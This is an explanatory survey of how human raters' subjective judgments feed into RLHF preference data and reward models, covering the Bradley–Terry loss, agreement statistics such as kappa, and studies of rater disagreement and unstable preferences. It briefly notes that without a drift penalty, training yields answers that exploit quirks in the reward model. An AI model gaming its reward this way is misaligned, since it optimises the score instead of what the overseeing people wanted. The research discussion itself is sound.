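# Rater subjectivity as a source of bias in human preference data and reward models

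## How do human ratings become a reward model, and what makes a criterion subjective?

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text. After this stage, called pre-training, it writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions well or refuse dangerous requests. Developers then train it further to do both, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers that the model has written, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. These people are raters (papers also call them annotators or labelers), and the records of their choices are preference data. Raters cannot read every answer a model writes during training, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices and score any answer.

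The score therefore depends on whatever standard the raters apply. This does little harm on questions of fact, as long as the raters look things up. But sensible people differ about tone and offensiveness, so scores for those may reflect the views of whoever happened to do the rating.

### From the rater's screen to the score

Suppose a user with a bad back asks how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult may take in a day. Response 1 gives only the correct limit, which is eight tablets in 24 hours with at least four hours between doses. Response 2 opens with sympathy, suggests a heat pad, and incorrectly states that the limit is twelve.

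Most companies do not disclose what happens next. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data along with an account of how it gathered them. The balance between human raters and LLM judges (language models that grade answers in place of people) in the latest models is also unknown. The fullest description of a recent pipeline comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents more than 40,000 comparisons. Its guidelines would have made raters skip a medical question, but the steps are the same for other questions.

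The rater reads the instructions, scores each response on five axes, and then says which response is better and by how much. The rater chooses from six grades, from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better) with no zero, or a seventh option, "neither response is valid", and writes a justification of 10 to 50 words. Raters may search the web to check claims but may not ask a chatbot.

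Three to five raters judge each pair, and an aggregation rule turns their votes into one label. If the five votes on the paracetamol answers are −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, the rule keeps the three closest together (−2, −2 and −1), averages them to −1.67 and rounds to −2. The votes of the two raters who preferred the kinder answer don't affect the label. Dropping them does no harm here because the kinder answer is also the dangerous one, but the rule works the same way when both doses are right and the raters differ only about tone. If even the closest three votes span more than two points, Wang and colleagues drop the pair, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something.

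Over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, but 85% of the raters for the general-purpose questions were in the United States, Britain or Canada.

The next step fits a reward model to the labels. Developers usually take a language model and replace its word-predicting output with a small layer that produces a single number, the score $r$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

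$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88%. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, over all pairs, the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right).$$

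If the model already scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 and training changes the model little. The loss rises to 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower, and the correction is large.

The formula assumes that each response has one underlying strength and that choices are noisy reflections of it, so it treats a rater with different taste the same as one who misread the question. According to Lambert, graded votes are usually reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", so "slightly better" counts as much as "much better". Meta kept the strength of preference as an extra term in the loss for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

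Finally the language model itself goes through reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs each time. In the last stage the quantity to maximize was the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

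$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, training tends to produce answers that score highly because of quirks in the reward model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from an exact formula for the best language model under this penalty, given any reward. Lambert's *Lecture 6* derives the formula step by step and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Developers can then put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

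### Checkable and judgment-heavy criteria

A criterion is checkable, or objective, if a reference source, a run of the code or an inspection of the text can settle whether a response meets it. It is judgment-heavy, or subjective, if informed and careful raters can reasonably disagree about it. For Response 1, the bare and accurate one, "cites the correct dosage" is checkable because the leaflet in the box gives the dosage, so a rater who marks the answer wrong has made a mistake. "Sounds caring" is judgment-heavy because one rater might find a plain figure considerate towards somebody in pain while another finds it cold, and no reference source could resolve their disagreement.

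*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) draws much the same line between the correct dose of a medication, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and offensiveness, which depends on what some community believes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) uses a scale instead. At one end are tasks such as counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document. In the middle are tasks such as classifying images, which guidelines can define well but which leave some real ambiguity. At the other end are tasks such as spotting sexist language, for which people must draw on their own background and beliefs. Disagreement about the count of "Susan" is noise to remove, while disagreement about sexist language is partly information and partly the mistakes of tired or confused raters.

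Subjectivity is better treated as a scale than as a sharp division, because many of the criteria raters see mix objective and subjective parts. "Gives safe advice" covers both whether the dose is right, which can be checked, and whether the answer should have urged a visit to the doctor, which can't. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers mark yes or no, in the same list, for whether a response satisfied a constraint in the instruction and whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. NVIDIA's coding raters had to decide whether a program had "sufficient comments", which involves both counting the comments and forming an opinion about whether they are enough.

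Even an overall grade such as helpfulness can depend mostly on facts. In *HelpSteer2*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that helpfulness scores correlated at 0.94 with correctness scores, up from 0.85 in the dataset before it, and at only 0.06 with verbosity, down from 0.26. They attribute the stronger correlation with correctness to newer models nearly always writing coherently, which left accuracy as the main difference between good and bad answers. The mix of factual and subjective judgment in the same criterion therefore changes with the responses being compared.

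Disagreement alone does not show that a criterion is subjective. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) adopts an existing division of disagreement into three causes, which are an ambiguous item, a subjective rater, or an underspecified task. Two raters who disagree about whether a response "sounds caring" may have different tastes, but they may also have read an ambiguous sentence differently or not been told whose feelings to consider. Coyne sees an underspecified task in InstructGPT's request that outputs be "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves raters to guess whether to apply company policy, their own view or the community's. Clearer instructions would resolve that kind of disagreement but not differences in taste.

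### Agreement beyond chance

Studies of disagreement need a measure of it, and the obvious one, the percentage of cases in which two raters agree, misleads when one answer is common. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 responses sounds caring. Both say yes to 68 and both say no to 8. On the other 24 they split, 12 each way. They agree 76% of the time. But each of them said yes to 80 responses, so two people saying yes at that rate at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

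$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.76 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.25,$$

where $p_o$ is observed agreement and $p_e$ is agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Had each rater said yes to half the responses, the same 76% would have given 0.52. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high; for evenly split choices between two options, that would be a kappa of about 0.45.

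Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. For three or more, Kraus and Kroll recommend Fleiss' kappa if every rater has rated every item and Krippendorff's alpha if not. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can be calculated even when some ratings are missing. On graded scales, a weighted version of kappa penalizes a disagreement between −3 and +3 far more than one between −1 and +1.

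A published kappa also depends heavily on what the developers did to the ratings before calculating it. In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest ratings per response and removed raters who often disagreed with the others. It reached 0.791 after they also dropped the responses on which raters still differed widely. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations. For the pairwise preferences from the same project, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 on about 12,000 pairs before filtering, compared with 0.878 on the 9,125 pairs in the released version. The 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference was also calculated after filtering, and Wang and colleagues credit the filtering for part of it. In MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, the unfiltered kappa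 is 0.268.

High agreement among raters may not even be desirable. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programs by violence and worked so hard on consistency that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Although the raters agreed with one another, hardly any viewers would probably have agreed with them.

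### Two meanings of bias

Bias is a systematic departure from a standard, and the standard depends on the kind of criterion. For a checkable criterion, the standard is the truth. If raters tend to accept a wrong dose when the answer sounds confident, their ratings are biased even if they all agree. A judgment-heavy criterion has no such truth, so the standard is what the target population thinks, that is, the people whose judgments the developers want the model to reflect. If 60% of that population would call Response 1 caring but only 40% of the rater pool does, the ratings are biased by 20 percentage points, even though no rater has made an error.

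Under this definition, the level of disagreement among raters does not show how biased they are. A pool of like-minded people may reach a kappa of 1 and be badly biased, while a pool that splits 60 to 40, as the population does, has a low kappa and no bias. A remedy can therefore raise agreement, or predict individual raters better, without reducing bias. For this reason, Coyne holds that agreement statistics suit ratings of fact but not ratings where raters stand in for a population.

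Someone also has to choose the target population. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves, and they screened applicants partly for agreement with the researchers. Coyne argues that complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced if the aim is to extend the designers' own judgment to new cases. The same pool may still be heavily skewed relative to the public.

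### The chain of claims

The argument that rater subjectivity biases reward models consists of six claims. Each depends on the ones before it. If any claim is false, bias does not arise in this way, though it could still arise in others.

1. Raters disagree mainly on judgment-heavy criteria. If they disagreed as much about facts, carelessness or hard questions would be the likelier cause.
2. The disagreement is stable. A rater who finds Response 1 cold today would find it cold next month. Random wavering tends to average out over many ratings, and settled preferences do not.
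3. The disagreement follows who the raters are: their age, say, or their politics or country. If taste varied only from person to person, with no link to anything that affects who gets hired, a large enough pool would match the population anyway. Ouyang and colleagues offer a small early test. They trained reward models on four-fifths of their labelers and found that accuracy fell only from 72.4% on those labelers' choices to 69.6% on the choices of the remaining fifth. But all of them had come through the same hiring process.
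4. The pool differs from the target population in those same respects. A pool drawn mostly from three English-speaking countries is a problem for a model with users worldwide only if judgments vary by country.
5. Aggregation and training turn the imbalance into a reward that leans in one direction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the fitted score depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers.
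6. The trained language model shows the lean in what it writes. A skew in the scores might be too slight to change its answers, or the penalty for drifting from the starting model might hold it in check.

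## Do raters disagree more on judgment-heavy criteria than on checkable ones?

Raters mostly do disagree more on judgment-heavy criteria, but the difference is modest. Studies that measure agreement separately for each criterion usually find higher agreement on correctness than on style. But raters also disagree about factual errors, and agreement figures for different criteria are hard to compare. An analysis of about 61,000 physician judgments found that knowing which criterion was being judged does little to help predict which answers physicians will disagree on.

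Raters disagree somewhat on almost any comparison, so a baseline is useful. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on ordinary judgments of helpfulness. The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers online and had three of them judge each of 1,000 pairs of responses from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which means that two raters chose the same response about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The new choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time.

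The screen blurred all the text except the words under the mouse pointer, which let the researchers record what each rater read. Raters who disagreed read about as much of the text as those who agreed, so skimming does not explain the disagreement. But the raters who disagreed read more slowly and went back and forth between the two responses more often, which suggests that some of them had no firm preference.

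### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* looks most closely at what such disagreements are about. It uses the individual ratings in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five raters per pair. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response separately on a five-point scale, so the researchers treated a one-point gap between two responses as a slight preference and a gap of two or more points as a clear one.

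A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had a clear preference. Raters diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters clearly preferred one response while others clearly preferred the other.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test the categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

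| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Underspecified task | Which reading of an unclear prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
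| Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the user | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to decline on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal against refusal | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to call the task impossible | 4% | 4% |

Verbosity is the most common source of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Disagreements over refusals are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's data on harmful requests, but rare in HelpSteer2, whose raters were instructed to flag unsafe content. What raters disagree about therefore depends partly on the prompts in the dataset.

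Errors are checkable, yet they play a part in 14% and 24% of the diverging pairs. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers, a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics could easily accept it. Raters who all notice a mistake may still disagree about how much it should count against an otherwise good answer, which is a matter of judgment. *Diverging Preferences* mentions both explanations but does not estimate how often each applies.

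The researchers conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or underspecified prompts. This supports the claim that raters disagree mainly on judgment-heavy criteria, but less firmly than it might seem, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the raters. They also agreed only moderately with each other on the labels, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. More importantly, they labeled only pairs on which raters disagreed. Nearly any two responses differ in length, so verbosity might turn up just as often among pairs on which raters agreed.

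Experts often disagree with one another, which suggests that missed errors are not the main cause of disagreement. Two of the four raters on each MultiPref pair were experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as having a graduate degree in the relevant field. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts gave a pair different labels 50.1% of the time. When the experts agreed with each other and the two ordinary raters did too, the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs. So at least on these easier pairs, errors that experts catch and other raters miss can account for only a small part of the disagreement.

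### Agreement by criterion

In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had the same raters score the same responses on five attributes, each from 0 to 4, so agreement can be compared directly across criteria. The kappas below are weighted.

| Attribute | Kappa at first | Kappa after filtering | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 1.27 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1.27 |
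| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.65 |

Raters agreed most on correctness, the most checkable of the five criteria. This was true before any filtering, but part of correctness's final lead comes from the filtering, because Wang and colleagues dropped responses on which raters differed widely about helpfulness, and helpfulness scores nearly match correctness scores.

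Other evaluations show a similar pattern. *LoCar* (2026), a test of voice assistants in cars, reports substantial to near-perfect agreement among human raters on the use of honorifics and the handling of harmful questions. Agreement was lower on conciseness and on whether the assistant asked for clarification when it should have. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three raters applied a checklist to 100 response pairs and agreed less about style than about explicit, observable features.

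Raters sometimes disagree more on a checkable criterion than on a judgment-heavy one. In *Autorubric* (2026), a second round of labeling on 50 items agreed with the original labels most closely on naturalness (a kappa of 0.870) and less closely on factual accuracy (0.622). The disagreements about accuracy were typically over whether omissions counted as factual gaps. Raters can thus disagree on a criterion that is checkable in principle if its definition leaves room for interpretation. However, the original labels dated from when the items were written, so this is not quite a comparison of two independent raters.

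Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, found that raters disagreed almost equally often on every criterion, from 84.5% of responses for sensitivity to 86.2% for helpfulness. But all five criteria were judgment-heavy. The study also counted any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement, which pushes the disagreement rate for every criterion towards 100% and hides differences between criteria.

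### Agreement by subject

The subject of a question also makes a moderate difference. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.503 for law and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Two experts chose the same report about 75% of the time in law and 67% in the arts.

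This evidence is indirect because the experts judged each report as a whole, and legal reports can also be tedious or badly organized. Lv and colleagues had also removed reports with evident factual errors, so the higher agreement on law does not come from easy choices between a right answer and a plainly wrong one.

Wang and colleagues found no such gap in HelpSteer3-Preference, where the weighted kappa is 0.896 for general questions, 0.894 for science and mathematics and 0.897 for code. But they calculated these figures after the filtering, which would have removed much of the evidence of any extra disagreement on general questions.

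Agreement on fiction can fall almost to chance. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories on five qualities and on overall preference. Alpha averaged 0.07, and two readers agreed only 54% of the time. Alpha was highest for empathy (0.186) and lowest for narrative complexity (0.018).

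The researchers argue that the readers weighed the qualities differently. They fitted a separate regression for each reader to see which qualities predicted that reader's overall preference. Two readers relied relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave high weight to most of the qualities. For six of the seven readers, answers on at least one quality matched the overall choice fairly closely, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.83, which random answers would not produce. Different weights can explain why readers who agree about every quality still prefer different stories, but not why these readers also disagreed about each individual quality.

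The narrow gap in quality between the stories may explain more. In an earlier study that used the same five criteria, the stories ranged from human writing to the output of weak models, and averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the newer study, where strong models wrote both stories in each pair, the comparable figure was about 0.27. Raters using the same criteria can therefore agree fairly well or hardly at all, depending on what they are comparing.

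Jha's results for MultiPref fit this explanation less well. The experts' majority label differed from the ordinary raters' about half the time, whether the two models that wrote the responses were close in overall quality or far apart. But a model's overall quality is only a rough guide to the quality of any single response, so the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair could still affect how often the groups disagree.

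### Why kappas for different criteria are hard to compare

Kappa can make a checkable criterion look worse than a judgment-heavy one even when raters agree equally often on both, because kappa falls when one answer is common. Suppose two raters agree 90% of the time on whether an answer's tone is caring, and equally often on whether its dose is right. If each rater calls half the answers caring, kappa for tone is 0.80. If each rater marks 95% of the doses as right, kappa for dose is −0.05.

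Graded scales have a related problem. The weighted kappa used for HelpSteer2 is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared gap between two raters}}{\text{mean squared gap expected by chance}},$$

and the bottom of the fraction grows as the scores spread out. HelpSteer2's coherence scores bunch near the top of the scale, and their standard deviation is about half that of the correctness scores. Working back from the final kappas and standard deviations gives a typical gap between two raters of roughly 0.7 to 1 point on all five attributes, and the gap is no wider on coherence than on correctness. Much of the difference between the kappas in the table therefore comes from the responses and not from the raters.

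The low kappa for coherence still matters for training. When nearly all responses are coherent, a typical gap of that size between raters obscures the small real differences between responses, so a reward model can learn little from the scores.

A single kappa for a whole rubric can make raters look more consistent than they are on its individual items. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), human raters had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 when the researchers pooled all the criteria. This was higher than the average kappa for the individual criteria, because differences between the criteria contribute to the pooled figure.

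### Physicians grading medical answers

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI, avoids some of these problems because physicians always make the same kind of judgment, marking whether a response meets a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

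Borgohain and Mariathas first divided up the variance in the yes-or-no marks. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of it and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8%, called the residual, varied from case to case. It includes disagreement between physicians, but also differences between responses that physicians may agree on, since some responses meet a criterion and others do not.

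A second analysis therefore treated disagreement itself as the outcome. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method. Knowing the criterion thus does little to predict whether two physicians will disagree about a particular response, which weakens the idea that disagreement belongs to certain criteria. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports a similar result for people grading student essays. Their agreement on comparable criteria varied from task to task, with no systematic pattern across groups of criteria.

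Physicians disagree noticeably more on some HealthBench criteria than on others, even though the criterion explains only a small share of the variance in disagreement. The disagreement rate is 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty and 30.0% for those about asking the user for more context. Whether two physicians disagree on a given case depends partly on chance, so most of the variance would remain even if the disagreement rate for every criterion were known. For example, if physicians disagreed in 14% of cases on half the criteria and in 31% on the other half, the criterion would still explain only about 4% of the variance.

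Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether judgment-heavy wording leads to more disagreement. They had three language models classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative (asking for an evaluation). More normative wording was associated with more disagreement, but the statistical model that included it explained only about 1.2% of the variation. The test was weak because the three language models agreed only moderately with one another and classed between 71% and 91% of the criteria as normative, which left few factual ones for comparison.

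Missing information made a clearer difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant context, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, and 13.2% where there was none. They disagreed about as often on open medical questions as on settled ones, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. Much of the disagreement that Borgohain and Mariathas could trace to a cause came from incomplete questions, which better prompts could fix, rather than from differences in values.

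### Agreement among LLM judges

Agreement among LLM judges can be high where agreement among humans is low. In 59 of 60 pairs in the study of short stories, a set of LLM judges favored the model trained to reason before answering, but that model received only 55.2% of the human votes. The LLM judgments alone might make psychological depth look like a nearly objective criterion.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that LLM judges and humans converge on fact-based items, so agreement among the judges is also agreement with people. On subjective items, the judges give too little weight to considerations such as affordability and reassurance, or ignore them, so their agreement with one another shows only that they neglect the same considerations.

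How often an LLM judge agrees with humans depends on which humans supply the labels. Jha tested three LLM judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the majority of ordinary raters more often than with the majority of experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

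## How much of the disagreement is settled preference and how much is unstable response?

People often give different answers when they judge the same thing twice, and this instability could account for a large part of the disagreement between raters. Its share is hard to estimate because the best repeat tests concern kidney patients rather than chatbot answers, and the most detailed study of preference data does not clearly separate instability from ordinary judgment. The share matters because random wavering, unlike settled preference, tends to average out. Separating the two requires more than a single round of ratings. For instance, the large case-by-case residual in the HealthBench marks may contain both.

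### Four things a rating can be

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether ratings are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. The paper distinguishes four kinds of response.

A non-attitude is an answer from somebody who has no opinion but has to give one. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost unrelated. A constructed preference is an opinion that the rater forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, a rater may find a reply that gives only a dosage cold when thinking of the user's sore back, but considerate when thinking of the user's hurry. A measurement artifact comes from the task, as when a rater misunderstands the scale or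 doesn't read the response. A stable preference stays the same over time, whatever the rater is thinking of and however the task is set up.

| Kind of response | Test | Telltale result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Ask the same question again later | The two answers are nearly unrelated |
| Constructed preference | Ask the same question in different words | The answer changes with the wording |
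| Measurement artifact | Swap the order of the responses, or include an obviously bad one | The rater favors a position on the screen, or praises the bad response |
| Stable preference | All of the above | The answer stays the same |

The tests overlap, since an opinion formed on the spot may also change when the rater sees the same question again. But they are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating project would add $250 to the cost.

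None of the tests detects raters who interpret a criterion differently but consistently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, each will give the same answer next month and pass. To find such differences, researchers have to interview raters or check whether groups that agree on most items split on a particular one. Until somebody clears up the misunderstanding, it is as stable as a difference in taste and can affect the reward model in the same way.

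### Looking for repeats in existing data

Preference datasets rarely repeat questions on purpose, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two of them for near-repeats. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the responses on a slider from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

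The search compared prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two prompts counted as similar if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. A pair counted as inconsistent if one rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within a rater's own scores.

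In PRISM, this produced 136 inconsistent pairs from 103 raters, or 20% of the similar pairs. But an appendix to the same paper reports 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (55%) at the same cutoff.

Neither percentage measures instability, because the matching compared prompts, not responses. PRISM shows participants up to four models' responses to their opening prompt, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports a median gap of 52 points between the highest and lowest scores in a conversation. A gap of 15 points may therefore mean only that one response was better. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 65 had identical responses, and in only 44 of those 65 pairs, the responses also came from the same model.

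Ghafouri and colleagues classified these 44 cases by hand as 25 non-attitudes (57%), 14 constructed preferences (32%), 4 measurement artifacts (9%) and 1 real but unsettled opinion (2%). One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers called a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called that a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A response that only repeated the user's question received 47 and 1, which they took as a sign that the rater hadn't read it the first time.

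These percentages cover only cases already selected for inconsistency, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. This is partly why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content were classified as non-attitudes.

Many of the 44 pairs may be identical responses shown together, rather than repeats over time. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two responses from the same model together. Kirk and colleagues note that these are more alike than responses from different models, and some could be identical. Several of the prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues quote are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled." Hardly anyone would type that in two separate conversations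 and get the same reply both times. Different scores for identical texts on one screen would suggest careless use of the slider, or a belief that the scores ought to differ, rather than a change of mind. However, the three scores for "Hello" cannot all come from one such pair, so this explanation cannot cover every case.

### Changing the wording

Nobody rated the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so the researchers tested sensitivity to wording instead, using seven pairs of similar prompts with 673 usable comparisons. One researcher judged that three of the pairs made equivalent requests. For those three, 71% of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power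 by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of animal abuse. In 8% of comparisons, raters scored the other prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points.

The first three pairs may not be equivalent. One consists of a question about which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs and a question about where its chief executive went to college. Li and colleagues also created their prompts by asking a language model for 11 versions of each original, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and keeping at most two. Prompts that look alike may therefore have been designed to differ in harm.

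### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistent raters tend to give lower harm scores. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and inconsistency correlated with a rater's mean score at −0.65. If this is right, inconsistent raters make the pooled judgment more permissive as well as noisier.

The measure of inconsistency compares a rater's scores on one theme, such as child harm or privacy, with random selections of the same rater's scores:

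$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}.$$

Raters whose scores sit near 100 have little room to vary. Dividing by the rater's own baseline partly corrects for this, since somebody who gives everything between 90 and 100 also has a small baseline variance. But the ceiling can compress scores for some themes more than others. Suppose a lenient rater gives 50, 70 and 90 to three prompts about child safety and 10, 30 and 50 to three about gossip. A harsher rater with the same views would add 40 points to each, but the scale stops at 100, so the scores become 90, 100 and 100 for child safety and 50, 70 and 90 for gossip. The ratio for child safety falls from 0.50 to 0.09, while the ratio for gossip rises from 0.50 to 1.03. The ceiling could therefore raise or lower a rater's average, and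 the paper has no separate test for it.

A more basic problem is that a rater's scores can vary within a theme without being inconsistent. PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts. A rater who distinguishes carefully between them will have high variance within a theme, while one who gives 95 to anything involving children will have low variance. The second rater will also be harsher on average, which could produce the correlation even if both raters' judgments are stable.

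This problem also affects the finding that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The simulation behind it repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published 18.6% fits only the sum of these two counts. The simulation also included no test of removing half the raters at random, which would also change some verdicts on borderline prompts.

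Age, gender, education, politics and psychological traits did little to predict inconsistency among the 97 raters. Taken at face value, this means that developers cannot reduce instability by screening raters on these traits, and that unstable answers are not concentrated in any one group. But if the ratio used to measure inconsistency also partly measures how finely people distinguish between prompts, the result is weaker evidence about instability.

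### Asking the same people again

A proper test of whether people give the same answer twice has to include planned repeats. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

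On average, participants gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when nearly everything favored one patient and less consistent when some considerations favored each patient. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study with 52 participants, likewise found that answers were more stable when the two patients differed more in priority.

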